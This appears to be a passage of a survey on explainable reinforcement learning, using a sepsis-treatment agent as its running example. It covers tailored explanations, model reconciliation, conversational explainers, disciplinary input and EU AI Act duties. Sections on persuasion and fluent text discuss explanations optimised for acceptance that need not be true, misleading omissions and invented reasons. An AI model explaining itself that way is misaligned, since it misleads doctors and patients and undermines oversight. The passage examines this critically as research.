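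Thirty people first tried three forms of explanation: sentences, decision trees and maps of important features. Most preferred sentences, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions with sentences than with feature maps. Decision trees took longer to read, but people using them were less likely to make several mistakes in a row. People did not perform best with the form they preferred, so letting them choose would have been a poor way to tailor explanations.

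Silva and colleagues then built software that chose a form of explanation for each person based on their feedback and mistakes. In a second experiment with 60 people, participants accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions with this software than with software that chose at random or followed only their preferences. But they found no significant difference between tailoring the form and giving everyone sentences.

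The comparison with sentences is more informative than the one with random choice, because software could beat random choice by learning that sentences work best for almost everyone, without finding any differences between people. If individuals needed different forms, tailoring should also have beaten the best single form. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage, because each participant tried the tailored version and only one of four alternatives. Most participants were university students with an average age of 25, so there may have been few differences for the software to find. The assistant was also a route planner with handwritten explanations, not a reinforcement learning agent.

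### Which claim has the most support

The best-supported claim is that people understand the same explanation differently. Tambwekar and Gombolay found that computer science experience changed how much an explanation's format helped people predict what a car would do. Paleja and colleagues found that an explanation that helped people less skilled at a task could hinder more skilled people. Both experiments measured performance instead of relying on ratings, but both used policies that people had written.

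The claim that recipients ask different questions is plausible but hard to test. A regulator clearly can't judge an agent's behavior across hundreds of patients from a chart about one of them. However, the evidence consists mainly of interviews, preferences and researchers' own assumptions, and some roles turn out to want the same information.

The evidence is weakest that tailoring explanations improves what people do. Silva and colleagues' software did no better than a single well-chosen form of explanation, and the sepsis experiments give little sign that senior and junior doctors need separate explanations. However, these experiments compared people who were much more alike than a doctor, a regulator and a patient's daughter are. None gave such different recipients two explanations of the same learned agent and measured what each group could do with them. Until someone does, a hospital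 has good reason to test its explanations on each group, but not to assume that each group needs its own.

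## Explanations that adapt to their recipient

Suppose a hospital tests its explanations and finds that doctors and relatives really do need different ones. Someone then has to build a system that produces both and gives each person the right one. Researchers at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar listed what this would involve. According to Baier and colleagues, an explanation module has to:

- select the item to explain, such as tonight's recommendation of a vasopressor
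- take account of the task context, for example whether the agent is predicting an outcome, improving a plan or presenting alternatives
- represent the user's information needs, which depend on what they want to know, their part in the interaction (learner, teacher or co-designer) and their professional role
- determine the AI system's own goals
- identify other relevant context, such as the user's expertise, the time of day and the organisation
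- choose an effective strategy for delivering the explanation

Even deciding what to explain can be difficult, because people leave out the alternative they have in mind. Someone who asks "Why did you open the door?" may mean "instead of leaving it closed" or "instead of opening the window". A doctor who asks "Why the vasopressor?" may be comparing it with fluid, a lower dose or waiting. One group at the seminar suggested assuming the alternative closest to what the agent did, or offering a list of alternatives drawn from user studies. With 25 possible dose combinations, the list seems safer.

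The same group discussed when a system should explain itself without being asked. Every explanation takes attention, so they suggested reserving unprompted ones for critical decisions, such as those that are hard to reverse, like giving a patient several litres of fluid. Explaining whenever the agent surprises its user sounds even better, but the group doubted that it was feasible, because a system has little evidence of what a person expected beyond simple signs such as eye movements.

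### A fixed version for each role

The simplest solution is to prepare one explanation template for each role. The doctor gets the reward chart, the patient's daughter gets two sentences about not giving her mother too much fluid, and the regulator gets a record of the policy's behaviour across hundreds of patients. A stakeholder model can supply the list of roles. The hospital can check every template in advance and test it on the people it is meant for, which is much harder with text that a program writes on the spot.

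But people in the same role need different explanations, and one person's needs may change by the end of a long shift. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system designed to adapt to these differences. It explains plans for teams of robots and human workers. The plans come from a planning program rather than a reinforcement learning agent. COMPASS starts with three profiles: experts in planning and robotics, domain experts such as finance staff, and non-experts. It then adjusts the tone, detail and format within each profile.

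COMPASS makes these adjustments with a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a model for making decisions when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is the user's level of attention and understanding. The program estimates it from observations such as whether the user accepts an explanation, then picks the style with the best expected result. A language model then writes the text. For example, an engineer could get a shorter explanation late at night than in the morning.

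Vázquez and colleagues used three language models to write 72 explanations for the three profiles and ran a study with 32 participants. They describe their findings on people's reactions as initial insights and the basis for a longer, more detailed study.

Profiles can also be learned from data. Saulières describes a method by Soni that groups users into types according to which explanations worked for them. It treats a new user's type as the hidden part of a POMDP and infers it from their responses. A nurse whose mother is the patient might first receive explanations meant for relatives and soon get those meant for clinicians.

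### Layers that the reader opens

A layered explanation starts with a short answer and lets the reader open more detail, so nobody has to guess how much the reader wants. For the sepsis agent, the layers could be:

1. the recommendation and its main reason, avoiding fluid overload, with a note that the agent scores the drug slightly lower on survival
2. the chart of all three reward types
3. the measurements that most affect each bar of the chart
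4. the agent's advice for similar patients, and how many of them were in its training records
5. the weights in the reward function, and who chose them

A doctor at three in the morning may read only the top layer, while a regulator may go straight to the bottom one. The note about survival belongs in the top layer because many people will read nothing else.

*Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) arranges such layers in a "ladder of intentions" according to the question each one answers. The bottom level explains why the agent took an action. The levels above it explain why the agent followed a particular policy, then why it put one aim before another and, at the top, what its designers intended. Each level gives the causes of the one below. In Montese's example, a self-driving car is about to change lanes when another vehicle cuts in, and the self-driving car brakes. A low-level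 answer is that it stopped to avoid a collision, while a higher-level answer is that it put safety before changing lanes.

"Intention" is a measurement here and implies no mental state. Researchers first propose an aim $d$, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and define it as taking a certain action $a_d$ in a certain set of states $S_d$. From recordings of the agent, they then estimate

$$I_d(s)=P\left(\text{the agent reaches a state in } S_d \text{ and takes } a_d \mid \text{it starts in } s\right)$$

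A high value could mean that the agent is pursuing the aim or that its surroundings would bring the aim about anyway. Montese is working on distinguishing these cases by calculating the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to achieve the aim. Methods that explain an agent's priorities this way are still in development. If an agent has a decomposed reward, its chart already shows which aims outweighed which.

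Layers leave much of the work to the reader. That suits the professionals whom Hoffman and colleagues interviewed, many of whom preferred to investigate for themselves, but it may not suit the patient's daughter. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) piloted a system that answers questions about plans. Lay users often struggled to think of questions, asked only a narrow range of them, and used the explanations less than the researchers had hoped. The researchers therefore added a component that suggests questions, and a layered display could do the same.

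### Correcting the recipient's model

Layers and fixed versions control how much the recipient reads, whereas *model reconciliation* involves looking for the misunderstanding that made the recipient ask. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced it for planning, where a program computes a sequence of actions from an explicit description of the task. They objected that earlier planners had explained their decisions only in terms of their own model, which they called a "soliloquy".

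Let $M^A$ be the agent's model of the task and $M^H$ the recipient's. A model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. The agent's plan $\pi^*$ is the cheapest in $M^A$, but some other plan looks cheaper in $M^H$, so the recipient is puzzled. An explanation $E$ is a set of corrections that replaces parts of $M^H$ with the corresponding parts of $M^A$. It is *complete* if $\pi^*$ is also the best plan in the corrected model. The *minimally complete* explanation is the smallest one that achieves this:

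$$E^*=\arg\min_{E}|E| \quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi^*,M^H+E)=\min_{\pi}C(\pi,M^H+E)$$

where $C(\pi,M)$ is the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$. To find $E^*$, a search program starts from the recipient's model and changes one fact at a time until the agent's plan comes out best.

Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to carry a block. The robot picks up the block, tucks in its arm so that it doesn't risk toppling over, moves and puts the block down. A person watching thinks the tuck is unnecessary because their model of the robot lacks three facts: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered body, and tucking the arm lowers the body. Adding the first fact to the person's model is enough to make the robot's plan the best one, so that fact is the minimally complete explanation.

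Such a short explanation can stop working when the person learns more about the agent's model. If they learn that moving requires a lowered body, but not that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. A *monotonic* explanation includes enough facts that no further truth about the model can undermine it. Here, it would also have to mention that tucking lowers the body.

### The doctor and the overload penalty

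Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, restated the idea for Markov decision processes, the framework that reinforcement learning uses. The person's model can then differ from the agent's in its transition probabilities, rewards, discount factor or starting states. A correction sets one of these parameters in the person's model to the agent's value, and an explanation of a policy is complete if the policy is optimal in the corrected model.

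In the intensive-care case, the agent gives fluid a Q-value of 1.5 and the vasopressor 3.0. Suppose the doctor agrees with the agent about what each treatment does but is wrong about the reward function in two ways. The doctor doesn't know that the agent penalises fluid overload, and thinks that it counts organ damage only half as much as it really does. If later treatment stays the same, the options look like this (again with invented figures):

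| The doctor's model | Fluid | Vasopressor | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | 5.25 | 4.50 | Fluid |
| After correcting organ damage only | 4.50 | 3.50 | Fluid |
| After correcting overload only | 2.25 | 4.00 | Vasopressor |
| After correcting both | 1.50 | 3.00 | Vasopressor |

The minimally complete explanation is that the agent penalises fluid overload. Telling the doctor about organ damage would be accurate but would not resolve the disagreement. Leaving it out does no harm, because the vasopressor still ranks higher when the doctor learns about it later. A colleague who already knew about the penalty but thought that the patient had received only two litres of fluid would need a different correction. The explanation depends on what each person has wrong, which cannot be inferred from their job title or level of expertise.

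This calculation assumes that someone knows the doctor's model. Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, estimate part of it from a single disagreement. The user proposes an alternative action, and the program looks for the reward weights closest to the agent's own that would make the alternative at least as good. For the doctor who proposes fluid, with $w_A=(1,1,1)$ as the agent's weights for survival, organ damage and overload, the problem is

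$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert w-w_A\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Q^{w}(s,\text{fluid})\ \ge\ Q^{w}(s,\text{vasopressor})$$

The answer is $(1,\,1,\,0.4)$ because the two treatments tie at an overload weight of 0.4. Changing the survival weight instead would require raising it from 1 to 4. The program would tell the doctor that they seem to care about overload 40% as much as the agent does.

The doctor actually gave overload no weight, and the estimate misses the mistake about organ damage. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of weights fit one choice and that the set they estimate can be far from the user's. The error is fairly harmless here because the message still draws attention to the penalty that matters. In their own example, a dispatcher wonders why both available repairers went to the same building, and the program correctly cites that building's higher penalty. They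 present the program as a proof of concept and did not test it on users.

Sreedharan and colleagues learn from earlier users which messages make which actions seem reasonable, instead of estimating the user's model. In their study, 45 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk watched a warehouse robot carry a fragile box and make a detour to an inspection station. Participants marked each move they found inexplicable and received explanatory messages between runs. The researchers excluded seven people who found nothing odd even before the first message, then trained a decision tree on the answers of the other 38. It predicted their judgements with a cross-validation score of 0.935.

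According to the tree, a single message that fragile boxes need inspection at that station would be enough. The formal method would also have included the fact that this box was fragile, but people could infer that themselves. Similarly, a doctor who hears that the agent penalises overload might infer that the patient has already had a lot of fluid. However, the researchers had deliberately given all participants the same background, so the result may not apply to a ward where doctors, nurses and relatives share one screen.

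### Why reconciliation is rare in reinforcement learning

In their 2026 overview, Baier and colleagues write that model reconciliation remains relevant to reinforcement learning but that very little work has applied it there. They think each subfield favours problems that are easy to tackle with the information it has available. A program can compare a planner's written model with another one line by line, but a model-free agent has no such model, so there may be no list of facts to compare.

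This obstacle is only partial. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (2022) argues that researchers can generate useful explanations from an incomplete model of the environment, even if the agent itself doesn't use one. The reward function is even easier to obtain, because designers usually write it down. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes RARE, a system by Tabrez and colleagues that gives people explanations to correct their understanding of the reward function in a shared task. Experiments with people supported this approach.

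The size of a policy is a bigger problem, because a policy covers every state the agent might meet, while a plan is a list of steps. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that, in all but the smallest problems, a user could hardly check the entire policy, so they concentrate on explaining behaviour the user has just seen. A doctor can check one recommendation this way, but a hospital committee can't use such explanations to decide whether to approve the agent.

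Chakraborti and colleagues also assume that people can compute the best plan once their model is correct. That is reasonable when a robot has only four steps to perform, but no doctor can work out an optimal policy over 750 patient states. A doctor who knows about the overload penalty may still not see why it outweighs everything else tonight. In practice, the correction would need the reward chart beside it to show its effect.

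### Explanation as a conversation

When users can talk with a system, they can say what puzzles them, so the system doesn't have to infer everything in advance. Earlier programs could answer questions about a policy only if the questions fitted fixed templates. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) calls such interactions rigid and uses a language model to interpret the questions instead.

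In the most ambitious of these systems, the language model chooses which explanation method to use. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assigns five roles to copies of GPT-4.1. A coordinator reads the question and chooses a tool, such as a ranking of the most influential measurements or a breakdown of expected rewards by type and time. An explainer puts the result into words. If the question requires new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that it does what the user asked, and a debugger helps repair it.

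*TalkToAgent* can also answer vague questions about alternatives. An engineer might ask what would have happened if the agent had been more cautious. The program translates "cautious" into a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and recalculates the agent's actions so that they change more gradually:

$$a_t^{\text{new}}=a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}+\alpha\left(a_t^{\text{old}}-a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\right)$$

If the sepsis agent had doubled a vasopressor dose from 0.10 to 0.20 in one step, then with $\alpha=0.5$ the dose would instead rise to 0.15, then to 0.175, and so on. The program simulates the result of this gradual increase and compares it with the result of the agent's choice. Kim and colleagues used a model of four connected water tanks, for which accurate simulators exist, but nobody has an equally reliable simulator of a patient in septic shock.

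The coordinator chose the right tool for 96.7% of questions, which is encouraging for people who don't know the difference between a saliency map and a counterfactual. But this figure only measures whether the system understood the user, who may still not have understood the agent.

Fouilhé and colleagues use language models more narrowly, to translate the user's question into a formal one and the formal answer back into ordinary language. A separate algorithm works out the answer. In their example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. When the parent asks how to find time to cook, the algorithm determines that cooking conflicts with the match, and the language model only phrases this result. Follow-up questions can be as short as "Can you enforce it?" because the model translating them can refer to the earlier conversation.

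There is some evidence that answering people's specific questions helps them understand learned policies. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tested answers to questions about when a team of agents would do something and what they would do. The answers improved participants' predictions and were rated highly. In another study in the paper, participants were better at answering questions about how the agents coordinated their tasks when they saw summaries of this coordination than when they saw a separate graph for each agent and had to work out the connections themselves. Participants earned a bonus for correct answers, which gave them a reason to concentrate that a tired doctor or a worried relative may not have.

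### When the system misjudges its recipient

An explanation tailored to the wrong person can be worse than a standard one, which is at least predictable. If a system mistakes a junior doctor for a senior one, it may leave out the very fact the junior doctor lacks. Kraske and colleagues' method can misjudge someone even in a simple case with three reward types, and Sreedharan and colleagues' method depends on new users resembling earlier ones.

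The recipient can often correct such mistakes if the system shows its assumptions. A line such as "This explanation assumes you know how the agent scores treatments" would let the doctor ask for more detail. Layered explanations also help, because anyone who finds the top layer too simple can open the next. Mistakes are harder to correct when the doctor doesn't notice that anything is missing.

Learning about users also means collecting data on them. A hospital system might record a doctor's every question, hesitation and rejected recommendation to estimate what the doctor understands. A doctor who suspected that managers could read the record might stop asking basic questions. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar listed how to learn models of users ethically as an open question.

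### When fluent text is wrong about the agent

A language model can write a sensible medical paragraph whether or not the paragraph describes the agent. *TalkToAgent* gives its explainer background knowledge about the field and instructs it to relate its output to that knowledge. This makes the text more useful to an engineer, but it can also introduce reasons that played no part in the agent's decision. Doctors might find such a reason plausible even if nothing in the reward function corresponds to it.

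The evaluator in *TalkToAgent* guards against invented code but not invented reasons in the explainer's prose. Fouilhé and colleagues limit this danger by giving the language model a finished answer, though the model can still rephrase it badly. A hospital could reduce the risk further by showing the chart next to the text and automatically checking that every reason in the text corresponds to a bar. Templates would be safer still, but they would bring back the rigid interactions.

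Readers may not catch such errors. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* cites research suggesting that people prefer text to graphics whatever their expertise, but that text can make them rely on AI too much. Montese adds that when an agent contains a language model, it may be difficult to trace reliably how the agent's inputs led to its actions. Even a careful explainer might then have no dependable account to pass on.

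### When tailoring becomes persuasion

Any system that adapts needs a measure of success, and agreement is the easiest to measure. COMPASS picks the style that users are most likely to accept and that should work best for them. Sreedharan and colleagues use a program that looks for the least burdensome set of messages that leaves few actions puzzling. They point out that the method doesn't require the messages to be true, and call the similarity between useful explanations and lies "rather troubling".

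In Silva and colleagues' driving experiment, the version of the software that followed only participants' preferences led them to accept more wrong suggestions and take longer routes, yet it received more positive feedback during the drive than the version that also considered their mistakes.

The better version combined two sets of probabilities for choosing a form of explanation, $d_P$ based on preference and $d_T$ based on performance:

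$$d_B=\lambda\,d_P+(1-\lambda)\,d_T$$

If the software predicted with 80% confidence that the driver would take the correct turn, $\lambda$ was 0.8 and preference counted most. If it predicted a particular wrong turn with 80% confidence, $\lambda$ was 0.2. Calculating $\lambda$ this way requires knowing the correct turn, which Silva and colleagues acknowledge may be hard outside a simulator. For example, nobody knows the correct treatment for every patient in septic shock. If a hospital used the agent's recommendation as the correct answer, the software would choose whichever explanation made doctors most likely to follow that recommendation.

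Model reconciliation has a similar bias. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states that it assumes the agent's model is correct, so only the human's model is corrected. But a doctor who has just seen clear lungs on a scan may be right to correct the agent. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) notes that an explanation can reveal an error in the robot's model, and Chakraborti and colleagues allow for people to negotiate changes to that model. A reconciling explanation should therefore come with a way for people to dispute it.

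Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider a setting in which a person teaches an agent what to aim for and corrects its mistakes. Explanations of the reward function the agent has learned so far show the person what it still has wrong. They propose an experiment to compare ways of giving such explanations. The panel of doctors who chose the sepsis agent's weights could use these explanations to check whether the agent had learned what they meant.

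An explanation can also persuade by leaving things out. Participants at the Dagstuhl seminar discussed whether an AI might ever tell a white lie, for instance to simplify a long explanation, and noted that omission can be a form of lying. Minimally complete explanations include only what is needed to make the agent's choice look best. An explanation for the doctor might therefore omit the lower survival score, which is the strongest argument against the recommendation.

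### When two people receive different reasons

At the morning handover, the night doctor says the agent recommended the vasopressor because it penalises fluid overload. A colleague who saw the same recommendation says the reason was the four litres of fluid on the patient's chart. Both are right, because each received the one fact they lacked. But they may conclude that the agent gives inconsistent reasons, or that one of them misread the screen. The patient's daughter, who heard only that the drug would spare her mother's lungs, may think the staff are hiding something.

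Layers largely avoid this problem, since everyone can open the same material. A hospital that prefers tailored versions could generate them all from one stored set of reasons and let each recipient see the rest. It would also need to record who received which version, so that a regulator could later find out what the doctor knew when prescribing. Some differences are legitimate because the agent's reasons have changed, for example after new laboratory results. Researchers at the seminar suggested that the system should then also explain why its earlier and later explanations differ.

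## What other disciplines contribute and how joint design works

Model reconciliation and conversational systems treat an explanation as an exchange between two parties. Psychologists, philosophers and linguists had studied such exchanges long before XRL existed, and Puiutta and Veith's third premise is that XRL researchers need what those disciplines have learned. It is fairly easy to check whether a finding from another discipline has changed what these researchers build or how they test it, but harder to say whether they needed it.

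### Psychology

XRL researchers who draw on psychology often cite Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In the talk *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* (2020), Miller reports that the explanations people give each other are contrastive, selected and social.

An explanation is shorter when the question names an alternative. A full answer to "Why is it a fly?" would list the insect's legs, eyes, wings and so on, but an answer to "Why is it a fly rather than a beetle?" needs only the features that differ between the two. Madumal, Miller and colleagues built this into how they use causal chains to answer "why not?" questions.

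People also select a few causes from many. Miller quotes the philosopher N. R. Hanson on a death in a road accident, which a physician might attribute to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake and a town planner to the tall shrubs at the turning. All four can be right, which lends some support to giving different people different explanations, although Hanson was making a philosophical point and not reporting an experiment.

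Selection can go wrong, as another of Miller's examples shows. A patient has gained weight and feels tired and nauseous. She may have stopped exercising (80%), caught glandular fever (50%) and picked up a stomach virus (50%), or she may be pregnant (15%), which would explain all three symptoms. If the first three causes are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. That is higher than the 15% chance of pregnancy, but pregnancy feels like the better explanation. Langer and colleagues cite research in which people preferred explanations with fewer causes. An XRL designer who relies on ratings may therefore favor a simple explanation when a more complicated one is closer to the truth.

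The third finding led Madumal and colleagues to draw up a protocol for explanation dialogues, in which the person asking can accept an answer, ask again or present a counterargument. Most XRL methods give an answer but don't allow any follow-up.

The *StarCraft II* experiment is the best evidence that these ideas help. Only the shortened chains, not the detailed ones, gave people a significant advantage over those who saw no explanation. This fits the finding about selection, but the scores for the two kinds of chain were too close to show that shortening the chains caused the advantage.

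### Philosophy

Philosophers distinguish kinds of explanation that a programmer might lump together. One group at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar discussed Daniel Dennett's distinction between *mechanistic* explanations, which describe how something works inside, and *intentional* ones, which refer to beliefs and goals. For the sepsis agent, a mechanistic explanation might be that the network's output rises as blood pressure falls. An intentional explanation would be that the agent chose the vasopressor to avoid fluid overload.

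Whether an explanation by purpose or by mechanism is more useful depends on the question. In an experiment by Vasilyeva and colleagues that Langer and colleagues describe, people asked to name something's function found explanations by purpose more useful, while people asked to name a cause preferred mechanisms. A developer looking for a bug and a doctor deciding on a treatment may both ask "why?" but want different kinds of answer.

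This distinction has changed at least one XRL design. Montese argues that highlighting input features doesn't give people the kind of explanation they expect, because people usually explain intentional behaviour by what someone was trying to do. Montese's software therefore explains a self-driving car's actions by purposes such as avoiding a collision. It has worked on data from real driving scenes, but Montese's paper reports no test of whether people understood the car better.

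Philosophers can also clarify what it means to understand an agent. Langer and colleagues say philosophers generally accept that there are several kinds of understanding. If so, researchers need a different task to test each kind. Participants can draw the system as they imagine it, think aloud while using it, predict its output, or say which additional data would make it more accurate. If researchers report only that participants "understood" the agent, readers can't tell which task the participants passed.

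### Linguistics

In 1975 the philosopher of language H. P. Grice proposed maxims that people follow in conversation, and linguists still use them. Speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more, say only what they have evidence for, stay relevant and be clear. Montese adapts these maxims to require that explanations of agents be concise, reliable, relevant and understandable.

The more useful part of Grice's theory is about what listeners infer. They assume that a speaker is following the maxims, so they read meaning into what the speaker leaves out, and a true statement can mislead them. For example, a doctor who reads "The agent recommends the vasopressor because it avoids fluid overload" may conclude that the treatments are otherwise about equal, when in fact the vasopressor scores lower on survival.

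A test of prediction could miss this error, because the doctor would still correctly expect the agent to choose the vasopressor for similar patients. To detect it, researchers would have to ask the doctor how the agent had rated the two treatments on survival. So far, though, linguistics has mainly contributed a list of requirements to XRL. Montese does not describe an experiment comparing explanations that follow the maxims with ones that break them.

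### Human factors and human-computer interaction

Human factors researchers have influenced testing more directly. Their concept of situation awareness underlies both the SAFE-AI framework and the test in which researchers freeze a task to ask questions. The cognitive science group at Dagstuhl used SAFE-AI as the starting point for its own classification of explanations.

The same discipline has drawn attention to the effort an explanation demands. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) divide building an agent into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and recommend different measures for each stage. They recommend measuring cognitive load from evaluation onward, and they also ask that explanations not intrude on the user's work during deployment. During development, an expert may want an exhaustive explanation and have time to read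 it. The experts in the *Minecraft* study, who did worse with explanations, illustrate why this advice changes once someone has a job to do.

Researchers in human-computer interaction are good at finding out what people want to ask. Liao and colleagues prepared a bank of questions to guide interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Winikoff and colleagues report that the bank covered a system's data, output, performance and overall workings, as well as "why?" and "what if?" questions about individual cases. It also included two less common questions: what would have to change to get a particular result, and what could change without affecting the result.

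Winikoff and colleagues built these questions into their scoresheet for explainability, a form assessors use to record what a system can explain. They also added questions about the future, such as whether the system will do something and why. When they tried the form on a program that explains teams of reinforcement learning agents, one of the program's questions, "When do the agents do this?", did not clearly match any of the types. They filed it under "what would have to change to get this result?", which is similar but not the same. The vocabulary came partly from work on classifiers and evidently needs some adjustment for agents that act over time.

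### What the law requires, and for whom

A user test can show what helps a doctor, but it can't determine a hospital's duties to its patients. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most duties on two parties. The *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it. The *deployer* uses it professionally. In the sepsis case, the company would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer. Three of the Act's articles on high-risk systems matter most for explanations.

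| Article | Who has the duty | To whom | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 86 | Deployer | A person affected by a decision | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

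The Act does not name any technical method. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* that the Act also leaves thresholds open, such as how certain a system must be before a doctor relies on it. Their team of lawyers and engineers examined a tool that helps an intensive care unit decide which patients can move to another ward. The tool predicts, among other things, how much longer each patient will need to stay. It is a prediction model rather than a reinforcement learning agent, but the legal questions are much the same.

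The team concluded that the tool is high-risk because it affects access to healthcare, a sensitive use listed in the Act's Annex III. Article 86 applies only to systems on that list, and only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient whom the hospital moved partly because of the tool's prediction could therefore probably ask for an explanation. The woman with septic shock may not have this right, because an agent that recommends drug doses would most likely count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and the 2024 text of Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason. Other rules, such as those on informed consent, may still entitle her to an explanation of her treatment.

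The 2024 text also set different dates for the two groups. All three articles were to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, and the requirements for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements to no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Under either timetable, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet bind the maker of a sepsis agent in December 2026 if the agent is high-risk only as a medical device. Whether they apply by then to the tool that helps allocate beds depends on the dates in the amended Act, so a hospital would need to check the current version.

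Legal analysis can change what an explanation has to cover. Hummel and colleagues noticed that deployers have two duties that concern patients. Article 26 requires the hospital to inform individuals when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies, to assess the risks to the fundamental rights of whole groups before they start using a system. A chart about one patient could help the hospital inform that patient but would be almost useless for assessing risks to a group.

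They also found that the provider can end up in the regulator's role, because the Act lets some companies assess their own systems. An explanation meant for a regulator might then have no outside reader. Hummel and colleagues warn against "XAI-washing", which means using explanations to justify an unsuitable system.

### Four groups at Dagstuhl

The Dagstuhl seminar gave researchers from several fields a chance to settle on common terms for explaining agents that make a series of decisions. They first worked in groups by field and answered the same questions. The reinforcement learning group started from existing surveys, including Puiutta and Veith's. Baier and colleagues set the answers side by side, and a selection looks like this:

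| | Planning | Robotics | Reinforcement learning | Cognitive science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is sequential decision-making? | Choosing each decision to optimise an objective, given a history | A series of decisions that each affect later states and decisions | An agent responding to successive observations | Moves between states, with choices that lead to decisions |
| What about the environment needs explaining? | The model of the environment, other agents and the user | Physical limits and faults, for example in sensors | Transitions, rewards and the discount factor | Nothing beyond the model of the user |
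| What does an explanation depend on? | Its scope, and the alternatives it compares | Whether someone asked, and which reasons matter to them | The methods of explainable AI in general | The user's goal, and how it changes |

Suppose a nurse mistypes a patient's fluid total and the agent recommends the wrong treatment. A roboticist would look for the fault in the input, which contains the error. A planning researcher might compare the agent's model of the patient with the doctor's, and a reinforcement learning researcher might check whether the recommendation was right given the reward function and the mistyped number. A cognitive scientist would first ask what the doctor was trying to find out. All these approaches are useful, but a team with only one of these specialists could easily miss the others.

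Some words meant different things even to members of the same group. In the cognitive science group, some members thought a goal could be part of a reward function, while others said that a goal usually describes a class of states. For the sepsis agent, a goal of the second kind might be "blood pressure above 65". A reward function would define how much organ damage is acceptable in return for reaching that pressure. A doctor who asks about the agent's goal could get either answer without realising there was another.

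"Completeness" is just as ambiguous. The planning group used it to mean both users' feeling that their questions had been addressed and knowing which aspects of a system an explanation can cover. In model reconciliation it has the formal meaning given earlier, and an explanation could meet that standard but still leave a doctor with several questions. A joint team would have to specify which meaning it intends before agreeing that explanations must be complete.

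The organisers eventually wrote a definition broad enough to cover all four fields: an agent makes a series of related decisions over time to optimise a goal, influenced by earlier decisions, current observations or projected future states. They accepted that a field may still need its own terms, and gave the example of a doctor who wants an explanation of a series of automated scan readings but has no use for the words "policy" or "reward function".

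*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) describes a one-day workshop with 33 participants: 15 people in machine learning roles, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. Groups of five or six, each with mixed expertise, tried to agree on a definition of explainability before discussing applications. The definitions varied, but all of them mentioned the context, the stakeholders, the purpose of the interaction and the need to condense. One policymaker called the technical community's definition "unsettling" because it focused on exposing a model's internals without a clear objective.

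Mixed groups probably expose such disagreements sooner, while separate groups give each field time to state its own view. Neither meeting tested whether its format led to better explanations. Neither had a group for patients or other people affected by a system, so the agreement they reached was among professionals.

### A joint design for the sepsis agent

Langer and colleagues suggest which disciplines should contribute to each stage of designing an explanation. This example applies their guidance to the sepsis agent, and its details and results are invented. The team starts before anyone trains the agent, so they can still influence the choice of reward types.

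A sociologist leads the search for stakeholders, with help from a lawyer. Langer and colleagues warn that their list of five classes relies mainly on computer science papers and may leave people out. On the ward, the sociologist notices the night nurses who enter the fluid totals and the families who follow conversations through an interpreter. The lawyer adds the former patients whose records will train the agent. Without these two, the team would probably list only the people its engineers already meet. In Hummel and colleagues' project, clinicians and machine learning researchers took part in the requirements workshop, but the project's table of stakeholders also lists correctness and fairness as what patients want.

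A researcher in human-computer interaction then finds out what people want to ask. Hummel and colleagues mapped the work of the intensive care unit in a workshop, interviewed clinicians, and followed one on their rounds to see how the process worked in practice. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, offer a questionnaire for this step. It covers the situation, the person's role and background, the information they want, and constraints such as privacy. The sepsis team might collect questions like these:

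| Who asks | Question | Type of question in the scoresheet | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Why the vasopressor rather than fluid? | Contrastive | Differences in expected reward, by type |
| Nurse | Will it recommend a higher dose after the next blood test? | Future | Likely next recommendations |
| Daughter | What would have to change for my mother to come off the drug? | "How to be?" | Measurements that would reverse the advice |
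| Manager | How well does it work for patients over 80? | Global | Results by age group |

Without this step, the engineers might give all four people the doctor's chart.

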